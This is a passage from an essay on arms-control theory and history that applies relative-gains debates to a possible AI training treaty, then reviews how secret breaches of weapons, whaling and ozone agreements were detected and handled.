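Keohane argues that institutions can help by making agreements easier to negotiate, setting common standards of conduct and giving each government better information about what the others are doing. A government is then more likely to notice cheating and to punish it in later dealings. But this assumes that the governments will still be dealing with each other on roughly equal terms. If one successful secret training run gave a state a decisive advantage, its rival's threat to race the next year would do little to deter it. The liberal argument is therefore stronger for limits that a cheater would need many years to exploit.

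### Grieco's reply

Realists objected that the liberals had dealt with only half of the problem. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist of the time, wrote in 1979 that insecure states ask which of them will gain more, not just whether both will gain. In 1988, the political scientist Joseph Grieco developed this into a full reply to the liberals in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care above all about preventing others from gaining on them, because a partner today might be a threat later and no world government would step in.

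Grieco expressed a state's view of a deal as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. Suppose a deal brings it 3 and its partner 5. Then U is 3 − 2k. With k at 0.5 the deal is worth 2 and the state should sign. With k at 2 the deal is worth −1, and the state should refuse, even if it is certain that its partner will keep every promise. The break-even value of k is 1.5.

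Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies. He expected it to be higher when the partner was a long-standing adversary, when the issue was security rather than wealth, when the state's own power was in decline, and when the partner could easily turn its gains into power in other areas. His main test, in a 1990 book, concerned trade rules that the United States and Europe had negotiated in the 1970s. He had less evidence on arms control between enemies, where k should be larger.

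Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula predicts cooperation in some cases where his written claim predicts refusal. Grieco had written that a state will turn down a deal if it thinks its partners will gain more than it does. But if a state expects to gain 25 and its partner to gain 60, and k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, which is positive, so the state accepts.

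Lieshout's more important criticism was that Grieco had not asked what would happen without the deal. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. In the example above, refusing was worth zero. If refusing instead leads to an AI race in which each side loses 4, it is worth −4 for any k, because the losses are equal. A state with k = 2 will then sign the unequal deal, which is worth −1. But if it expects to win the race, gaining 1 while its rival loses 1, refusing is worth 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and it will not sign. Two officials who care equally about China's relative position could therefore disagree about a treaty if one expects the race to end in shared disaster and the other expects to win it.

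### From a trust dilemma to a prisoner's dilemma

Relative gains can undermine even an equal deal by making cheating more attractive. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) examined how payoffs change when states care about both absolute and relative results.

Suppose a state gives a weight of r to its lead over its rival and 1 − r to its own payoff. It then values an outcome at

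(1 − r)V + r(V − W)

Apart from a change of scale, this is Grieco's formula with k equal to r / (1 − r).

In the trust dilemma, joint restraint gives each side 4, with no gap between their payoffs, so a state values it at 4 − 4r. A state that cheats alone gets 3 and its rival gets 1, so it values cheating at 3(1 − r) + 2r, or 3 − r. It values the race at 2 − 2r and being cheated at 1 − 3r.

| r | Joint restraint | Cheating alone | Race | Being cheated |
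|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Cheating alone becomes better than joint restraint once r exceeds one third, because 3 − r is then greater than 4 − 4r. For r between one third and 1, the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that was happy to comply as long as its rival did now has a reason to cheat, even though the technology and the treaty are the same.

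Smaller values of r also make agreement harder. With r at 0.2, a state is still in a trust dilemma, but it needs to be 75 percent sure that its rival will show restraint, rather than 50 percent, because it gains less from joint restraint and loses more if it is cheated.

Inspection can partly offset this. At r = 0.5, the detection formula from the prisoner's dilemma gives (2.5 − 2) / (2.5 − 1), so a one-in-three chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. At r = 1, the state cares only about its lead, so detection would have to be certain to deter cheating. Even then, the state would gain nothing from the treaty, because joint restraint and the race are both worth zero to it.

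The game is also harder to turn into a prisoner's dilemma when both sides gain more from joint restraint. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs for AI, joint restraint is worth 10 − 10r and cheating alone is worth 2 at any value of r, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when r is above 0.8. People who think an AI race would probably end in disaster can therefore accept much of the realists' argument and still think a treaty is possible. Snidal similarly found that relative gains matter much less if the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma.

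His other main result was that relative-gains concerns matter most between two states and matter less as more states are added. Take the deal that gives State A 3 and State B 5. With only two states, A values it at 3(1 − r) − 2r, or 3 − 5r, and refuses if r is above 0.6. Now add State C, which is outside the deal and gets nothing, and let A compare itself with the average of the other two. That average is 2.5, so A finishes 0.5 ahead and will accept the deal even if it cares only about its relative position. If A refuses, B may make the deal with C, and A will fall behind both of them.

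In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. The example also depends on the assumption that A worries equally about B and C. If B is a powerful adversary and C is a small country far behind, the average means little and A again faces the two-state case.

### When a rival can use its gains

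Grieco and Snidal both treated concern for relative gains as part of what states want. Robert Powell tried to explain that concern instead in his 1991 article *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. The states in his model care only about their own absolute gains, but over more than one period. After the first period, either state can attack the other, and the one that gained more has a better chance of winning. Whether a gap in gains matters therefore depends on whether the losses from fighting are small enough to make an attack worthwhile.

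In a simplified version with invented numbers, A and B are equally strong, and a deal would again give A 3 and B 5. In a later war, the winner would take 10 from the loser, and each side would lose c by fighting. Without the deal, each has an even chance of winning, so neither expects to gain by attacking. B's larger gain from the deal would raise its chance of winning to 70 percent. B could then expect to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 − c, or 4 − c, by attacking.

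If c is 6, B will not attack, so A can safely take its 3 and ignore B's larger gain. If c is 1, B will attack. A would then gain 3 from the deal and lose 4 + 1 in the war, for a total of −2, so it refuses the deal. An observer might conclude that A has a high k, although A does not care about the gap for its own sake.

Naval negotiators had made a similar argument in London in 1930, when Japan asked for 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers and the United States insisted on 60. According to Jervis, the Japanese spokesman said that the difference would make an American attack possible, and American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan in its home waters. The same gap in merchant ships would presumably have worried the negotiators less.

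Powell's approach improves on a fixed k because it predicts when concern about relative gains should appear and disappear. Grieco thought the model constructive but too narrow, since it left out other reasons for a state to be sensitive to gaps. For instance, a stronger partner can extract concessions without using force, by threatening to cut off trade or technology that the weaker one depends on.

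By the time *Neorealism and neoliberalism* (Baldwin 1993) collected the main articles, the two camps were closer than their labels suggested. Keohane conceded that he had paid too little attention to how states divide the gains from cooperation. He accepted that relative gains matter when a partner may later use them to do harm, but denied that states are always in that position. Most of the remaining disagreement was about how often they are.

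Another possible liberal answer was to divide the gains more evenly. If B hands over 1 of its 5, both sides end up with 4 and the deal is worth 4 to A, however large k is. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi (2001), in *L'orizzonte della cooperazione*, argue that such payments can in principle always solve the relative-gains problem. When they fail, it is because A cannot be sure that B will keep paying, so the fear of an uneven bargain is really a fear of broken promises. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) also criticizes the distinction between absolute and relative gains, since any division of a good is relative.

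No government can be certain that a rival will keep its side of a bargain. In the Washington naval bargain, Japan accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for the United States leaving islands unfortified, and the arrangement lasted until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. An AI bargain might be harder to reverse. If China paid the United States to give up its lead and then stopped paying, the United States could resume training but could not recover the lost months.

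### Which beliefs about AI make the problem worse

The two formulas do not specify values for k and r, and people who disagree about AI treaties often seem to assume different values.

Concern about relative gains depends partly on how many countries an official thinks matter. An American official who thinks China is the only serious competitor will give full weight to every Chinese gain, as in Snidal's two-state case. An official who expects several countries to build frontier models will worry less about a gap with any one of them, provided the others also accept the limit. If a capable third country stays outside the limit, it will gain on the two that would accept it, which gives each of them a new reason to refuse.

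A gap in gains also matters more to a side that expects leads to last. The deal that gives A 3 and B 5 once creates a gap of 2, and A, with k at 0.5, may mind that gap in every year that it persists. If half of the remaining gap closes each year, the yearly gaps add up to 4 and the deal is worth 1 to A. If only a tenth closes each year, they add up to 20 and the deal is worth −7. People who expect AI systems to speed up the development of their successors may think the gap would grow instead, in which case A would refuse the deal at almost any k above zero. In 2025 and 2026, researchers took up the evidence on how long a lead would last.

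The belief that a state could turn an AI lead into usable force probably matters most. On Powell's reasoning, two countries with secure nuclear weapons should be able to tolerate quite large gaps in wealth or technology, because attacking would do the stronger side far too much harm. That changes if AI might let one side disarm the other. Jervis's stable world of missile submarines depended on neither navy being able to find the other's boats, and he warned that effective antisubmarine warfare would give the advantage back to the offense. A government therefore has much more reason to care about who is ahead if it expects advanced AI to locate submarines than if it expects AI mainly to raise productivity.

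## 1989 to 2019: secret breaches of arms treaties come to light

Diplomats knew that a state may sign an arms limit and break it in secret long before scholars modeled the problem. The Versailles treaty of 1919 barred Germany from having tanks and military aircraft, but by the end of the 1920s the German army was training with both at secret bases in the Soviet Union. Japan built heavy cruisers above the 10,000-ton limit in the Washington naval treaty and reported that they complied. Evidence about four later breaches shows more fully how long a government can hide a violation and what other governments do once they find it.

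### The Soviet biological weapons program

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain, which had already closed its own program, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The British draft covered research and provided for on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system.

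At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons program. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some run by the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and the rest by Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian enterprise. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second in command, said he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told Congress that Biopreparat made up more than half of the program. His count of facilities is hard to reconcile with Leitenberg's. Nobody disputes that the program was the largest of its kind any country has run.

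Western governments suspected Soviet cheating early on. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people who lived downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1984 the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that Washington had known of the program "for many years".

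In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the leading institutes of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, he revealed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Satellites could photograph the laboratories, but much of the equipment used to make biological weapons also makes vaccines, so photographs could not prove that a laboratory was making weapons. The consultants who worked on atomic control in 1946 had worried about the same difficulty.

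The two Western governments at first kept the news to themselves. President Bush did not mention it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta that December. The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on May 14, 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) made public Kremlin papers showing that Soviet officials spent these months arguing about how much to admit. In January the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defense minister objected that this would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry backed down.

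The day after the protest, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent Gorbachev a very selective account of the program. Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to their own president as well as to the outside world. Leitenberg agrees that the military habitually did so, but he is certain from Politburo documents that Gorbachev knew the program existed and was illegal. By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders or senior officials pressed Moscow to stop as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Western experts made a first round of visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

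Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program under American pressure in early 1992 and ordered an end to it. Alibek defected the same year and supplied much more detail. By September the United States and Britain believed the work was continuing, and they got Russia to promise access to its military laboratories. Russia reported that it had cut its military biological staff by half and its research funding by 30 percent, according to a joint statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Yet a record from the Clinton Presidential Library (1994) shows that in January 1994 President Clinton told Yeltsin that American officials still believed illegal work was going on. The talks on access collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three military laboratories remained closed to outsiders, and nobody abroad could say whether or when the program had ended.

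### Did an American deception encourage it?

The Soviet leaders who approved the expansion may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to spread the story that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

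In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst who specialized in the Soviet Union, suggested that the deception had backfired. He identified Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, as one of the channels for the false reports, and pointed out that Moscow stepped up its biological work at about the time it received them. He also found a reference in a Communist Party index to a top secret decree of August 1967 that reviewed the evidence of a large American program and ordered matching preparations, but he could not obtain the decree itself. The decree is limited evidence that the deception backfired, because in 1967 the American program was real and no treaty banned it.

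If Garthoff is right, Moscow was in a trust dilemma, and a false story helped persuade it that Washington would cheat.

Specialist historians have been more cautious. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a 900-page history of the program in 2012, called the deception "a horrendous mistake". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they thought it may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as writing that the deception may also have led to a massive expansion of work on anthrax. But two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, in his view, it had not affected the decision to violate the convention.

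Leitenberg had interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists. He also noted that party documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American messages. The omission proves little, because officials writing in 1986 had little reason to explain a decision made 15 years earlier, and the papers from the time of the decision are still secret. The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because the false story circulated from late 1969 to mid-1971, and Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, can date the decision only to between 1969 and 1971.

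Zilinskas offers an explanation that does not depend on the deception. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West, and the ambitious biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the party would refuse to fund ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. His ally, General Yefim Smirnov, had run the biological program since the 1950s and had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made it pointless. Both men benefited from the claim that the Americans would turn genetic engineering into weapons. They would have found support for that claim even without a double agent, because Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to help generals get funding. Soviet officers also tended to assume that articles in American military journals reflected official policy, as such articles usually did in Moscow. The program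 also dated from 1928, long before anyone in Moscow worried about American biological weapons.

Suspicion still helped to keep the program going. Former scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that everyone in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB said the United States was developing biological weapons and the Soviet Union must do the same. Some of the scientists found the briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services knew the American program had ended but did not necessarily tell their subordinates.

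American openness did little to change this. The United States let journalists watch it destroy its stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, but he complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons designers apparently exploited this openness by copying technical details from reports that the American military had published or declassified. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation to several former American weapons sites. He later wrote that he came home convinced the American program was over, but that the Soviet military wanted a report claiming the opposite.

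The deception probably gave people who already wanted the program another argument for it. There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union would have complied with the convention without the deception.

### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. It permitted large radars for warning of an attack, but such radars can also help guide a nationwide defense, which the treaty banned. To prevent this, each country could build new early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward.

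In 1983 an American satellite on a routine sweep photographed a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that had probably been under construction since around 1980. In August, *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, publicized the discovery and complained that the Reagan administration had said nothing about it. The administration accused Moscow of a violation soon afterward.

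Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which would have been legal. They also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radar at Thule, Greenland. Krasnoyarsk was a much clearer case than most earlier American complaints about Soviet compliance. Those had fallen into gray areas that the two sides could settle by clarifying the rules, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000).

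In private, experts on both sides largely agreed about the radar. A June 1986 CIA report in the National Security Archive correctly concluded that it would close a gap in the Soviet early-warning network. The planners had put it in the wrong place to save money and keep it near transportation. That December Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. He added that the Soviet government had repeatedly told the Americans the radar was for monitoring space.

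At a review of the ABM Treaty in August 1988, the United States said that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the Soviet Union demolished the Krasnoyarsk radar. It also said that it might declare a material breach, the legal step toward abandoning the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). American officials also looked for a way to let Moscow save some of its investment. The Office of the Historian's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* includes one idea, which was to dismantle the radar and perhaps build a space facility on the site. Gorbachev proposed an international space research center that October, but the incoming Bush administration insisted on demolition.

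In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation and would come down. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports him saying that his government's policy was now to acknowledge and correct its mistakes. But a government that admits one breach may still be hiding another. Pasechnik defected that same month, and the following August Shevardnadze assured the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons."

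The United States had pressed much harder and more publicly over the unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk than it later did over the biological weapons program. It had a satellite photograph of the radar, whereas its best evidence about the laboratories came from a defector. Politics probably mattered as well. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted that Krasnoyarsk had strengthened President Reagan's case for building American missile defenses. By 1990, however, Gorbachev was losing power and negotiating over German reunification, and Western leaders had reasons not to humiliate him.

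### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

Iraq had promised under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and it let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material it declared. Inspectors visited its main research center, Tuwaitha, about twice a year during the 1980s and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists at other sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha were secretly learning to enrich uranium for a bomb.

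The secret effort began in earnest after Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor in June 1981 to stop a suspected weapons program. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Saddam Hussein had not launched a covert weapons program before the attack, and that the attack led him to commit to one.

The program came to light because Iraq lost a war it had started for other reasons. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. The ceasefire terms let inspectors search anywhere in the country, including sites Iraq had not declared. In June 1991, a defector and American satellite pictures helped them find a truck convoy carrying away enrichment equipment. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the convoy. In September, another team found documents about bomb design, and Iraqi forces held the team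 in a Baghdad parking lot for four days.

Western intelligence agencies had known that Iraq was interested in a nuclear bomb and was buying suspicious equipment, but they had missed the size of the effort and one of its main methods. The United States had used that method during the Second World War and then given it up as inefficient, and the agencies had not expected anyone to revive it.

Even inspectors with extraordinary powers did not find everything quickly. Iraq admitted only in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected, that it had begun a crash project in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. The agency eventually concluded that Iraq had produced no more than a few grams of weapon-grade material. Without the war, Iraq would have needed one to several more years to build a bomb, according to most estimates.

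Before 1991 the IAEA mainly checked that states' declarations were correct, but now it also had to check that they were complete. In 1992 its governing board reaffirmed that it could demand special inspections at undeclared places, and in 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must report a wider range of activities, including some that involve no nuclear material. It must also admit inspectors to more sites at short notice and let them take environmental samples, which can reveal tiny traces of enrichment. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline it, although doing so looks suspicious.

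### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is often cited as a model of verification. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional. By the summer of 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles (1,846 Soviet and 846 American) while the other side's inspectors watched. Each country also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants around the clock until inspections ended in 2001.

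According to the American government, Russia had secretly begun developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by about the mid-2000s. In November 2018, Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, described how Russia had disguised the tests. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed a country to test sea- or air-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each kind of test might have looked legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a range the treaty banned.

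The tests began in the late 2000s. American officials seriously suspected a breach by about 2011, raised the issue with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. Russia denied that any such missile existed until the United States published its name in late 2017. It then acknowledged the missile but said its range was just under the limit. It also complained that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. Washington never released the full evidence for its finding, though its NATO allies endorsed the finding in December 2018.

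The inspectors at the factory gates would probably not have detected the 9M729 cruise missile even if they had stayed, because the plant they watched made ballistic missiles and a different company developed the 9M729. The inspections were designed to confirm that known missiles had been eliminated, and they did that well. Both countries relied mainly on satellites and other national technical means to detect new missiles.

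The United States stayed in the treaty for five years after accusing Russia, while imposing sanctions and starting research on its own missile. It withdrew in August 2019. Russia's violation was the official reason, but American officials also wanted to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned type. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, which surveys American compliance reports from 1984 to 2020, finds that Moscow has alternated between aggressive violation and periods of better behavior. The treaty began in 1987, during one of the better periods, and ended during a period of aggressive violation.

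### Detection lags and the balance of power

The table measures each lag from the start of the breach until another government had strong evidence of it. Most starting dates are approximate. The lag for the biological program is measured from the date the convention took effect.

| Breach | Start | Strong evidence | Lag | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 | About 14 years | Admission in 1992; no confirmed end |
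| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1980 | 1983 | About 3 years | Admission in 1989, then demolition |
| Iraqi nuclear program | Early 1980s | 1991 | About 10 years | Inspectors dismantled it after the war |
| 9M729 missile | Late 2000s | 2011 to 2014 | About 3 to 6 years | Russia deployed it; the treaty ended in 2019 |

Outsiders were quickest to discover things that satellites and other remote sensors could observe, such as a giant building with a distinctive shape or a missile in flight. Work inside ordinary-looking laboratories stayed hidden two or three times as long, and outsiders learned its true scale from defectors or after a military defeat. Secret AI training would fall somewhere in between, because a large data center is hard to conceal but an aerial photograph does not show what its chips are computing.

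Finding a breach often did not resolve it quickly. The Soviet Union took six years to admit the Krasnoyarsk violation after a satellite photographed the radar, twice as long as it had taken to find the radar. Inspectors ended a violation quickly only in Iraq, where a victorious army backed them. These delays support Fred Iklé's 1961 warning that detection would not be enough.

None of the four breaches changed the balance of power. The Krasnoyarsk radar never went into operation. The 9M729 increased the threat to Europe, but Russia could already reach the same targets with the ship- and air-launched missiles that the treaty allowed. The Soviet biological program was large, but it could not have delivered its weapons to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and Leitenberg found that its stockpiles still held no genetically modified strains in 1990. NATO could also have answered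 an attack with nuclear weapons. In the terms of the earlier games, the response window never closed, because the Soviet Union gained little from 14 years of successful cheating.

Iraq came closer to gaining an advantage from its breach. It might have had a nuclear bomb by the mid-1990s, which would have made other states far more cautious about fighting it. Ten years of routine inspections had not uncovered the weapons program. If Saddam had waited to invade Kuwait until the bomb was ready, the coalition would have learned of the program too late to stop Iraq from building one.

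## 1993 to 2021: secret breaches of whaling and ozone agreements

States and companies have also cheated on agreements about natural resources, where they have fewer military secrets to protect. Outsiders took 45 years to learn the true size of the Soviet whale catch, but only about five years to discover that someone was producing a banned gas that damages the ozone layer.

### The missing whales

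Fifteen nations signed a whaling convention in December 1946. Its governing body, the International Whaling Commission, limited catches, protected some species and set minimum lengths for others. Each country reported its own catch.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and began falsifying its reports in 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and did not report about 179,000 of them (about 177,000 by their regional totals). In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks but the Soviet Union reported only 2,710, and they killed 3,368 southern right whales, a protected species, of which it reported four. It also overreported its fin whale catch, perhaps to account for some of the oil and meat.

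Production targets drove the fraud, which had little to do with fear of a rival. State planners set each fleet's target without asking how many whales were left. Crews who met it earned a bonus of 25 to 60 percent of their salary, and planners often raised the next year's target to whatever the fleet had just achieved. In 1966, 73 percent of the whales killed by the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet were illegal, and the fleet still missed its target. Two years later the Soviet inspectors on board received two telegrams at once, an objection to the killing of undersized whales and a suggestion to produce another 12,000 tons, and the fleet kept killing undersized whales.

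In this case a ministry had strong reasons to cheat that the country as a whole did not share. The simple games leave this out because they treat a state as one player with one set of payoffs. When whalers or scientists asked questions, they were told that every other country was cheating too. The KGB told scientists in the biological weapons program much the same thing.

### Seventeen years of delay

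Norway first proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in 1954. Soviet biologists understood that their fleets would have to stop catching whales illegally if observers came aboard. According to a secret fleet report from the 1961–62 season, illegal whales made up 60 percent of the Soviet Antarctic catch.

Soviet delegates delayed the observer scheme rather than rejecting it outright. They declined to discuss it while Norway and the Netherlands were temporarily outside the convention, then until five governments had ratified a deal on catch shares, and then until the other governments agreed to renegotiate the shares. At one point the Soviet commissioner wanted only observers from communist countries on Soviet ships. Japan often helped with the delay, and some of its whalers were falsifying their own figures. The commission accepted the scheme in 1971 and started it in 1972.

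*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reported that the observers ended the large-scale fraud but not all of it. Japanese observers sailed with the Soviet fleets and Soviet observers with the Japanese ones. Some of the Japanese, whose country was buying Soviet whale meat at the time, knew about illegal catches and let them pass. Crews could also distract an observer for the half hour they needed to cut up a protected whale. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, crews illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year with observers aboard.

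Other whaling nations had suspected cheating since the 1950s, though probably not on such a scale. From 1959 the Soviet Union agreed to take only a fifth of the Antarctic catch. Its two fleets could easily have caught that much, yet it doubled the number of fleets to four. Other governments may have assumed that Soviet whaling simply lost money. In the early 1960s a committee of three scientists examined the catch statistics. Every other country's whalers were catching fewer and smaller whales for the same effort, but the Soviet figures followed no pattern. The committee left most of the Soviet figures out of its analysis. A Soviet captain told one of its members, Sidney Holt, not to waste too much time on them.

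Humpback numbers collapsed so quickly that whaling stations in eastern Australia and New Zealand had to close, but nobody made a formal accusation. Norwegian whalers complained among themselves that the Soviet Union voted for strict limits because the limits restrained only its competitors. They kept quiet at the commission because they feared Moscow would withdraw, and the convention gave them no procedure for reporting another country's violations. Fred Iklé had worried that governments would respond weakly to a detected breach, but these governments did not even ask for an investigation.

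The full story of the Soviet whaling fraud came out in November 1993, six years after the whaling ended. Alexey Yablokov, a biologist who advised President Yeltsin, described it to 1,500 scientists at a marine mammal conference. In Alfred Berzin's memoir *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, the editors call Yablokov's speech "a national confession". Robert Brownell, an American government biologist, then enlisted former Soviet colleagues to reconstruct the true catches, according to ODU Magazine. Some had sailed with the fleets and recorded what they saw in secret reports, which Soviet law forbade them to reveal.

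### A banned gas in the air

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, and governments reported almost no production from 2006 on.

Scientists can check such reports without access to a factory, because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and lasts for decades. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) used air samples from remote stations. They assumed an average lifetime of 57.5 years for the gas, so its concentration would fall by about 1.7 percent a year without any emissions. Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by 0.85 percent a year, so emissions were replacing about half of what the atmosphere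 destroyed.

Leaks from old foam and refrigeration equipment could explain most of those CFC-11 emissions. The gas's concentration should have fallen faster as the old stock ran down, but the decline slowed to about 0.4 percent a year by 2015–17. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000.

The researchers then tested innocent explanations. Changes in upper-atmosphere circulation could have slowed the decline in concentration, and might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions. But the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by half, and in their simulations this happened only when emissions rose. Leaks from old products seemed an unlikely cause, because the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years, so the remaining explanation was unreported new production.

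The air samples also showed roughly where the CFC-11 was coming from. In autumn, the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii often receives air from eastern Asia. After 2012, samples that contained more of that region's other industrial gases also contained more CFC-11, which had not been true before.

In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They explained in Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, that they used weather data to simulate how plumes of the gas would travel and compared the results with the stations' measurements. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than before, mainly because of increases in Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise.

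Identifying the companies that used CFC-11 required talking to them. *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* (2018) reports that 18 companies in 10 provinces confirmed to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used the gas. Executives said the practice was common in the industry.

Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that they dropped 26 percent in one year, to about their level before 2013. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and colleagues, 2021) found that the region's emissions had also returned to their earlier level. It suggests that prompt reporting and Chinese action may have prevented any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery. The discovery may not fully explain the decline,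 though, because the study's evidence suggests that production fell during 2017 and 2018, and the first paper reporting the discovery appeared only in May 2018.

Air measurements still left much unknown. Most of the new gas probably went into foam, which will release it over decades, so the stations recorded only a fraction of what factories had made. Montzka and colleagues estimated unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. When they wrote, nobody had identified the sources of the rest of the global increase.

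### Cheating by firms and by states

The Soviet government ran the whaling fleets, set their targets and sent false figures abroad. In the CFC-11 case, the evidence points to companies breaking Chinese law. In China Daily's *Ministry reiterates zero-tolerance toward use of banned ozone-depleting substance*, an environment ministry spokesman says it is illegal to produce or use the gas in China and promises to punish offenders.

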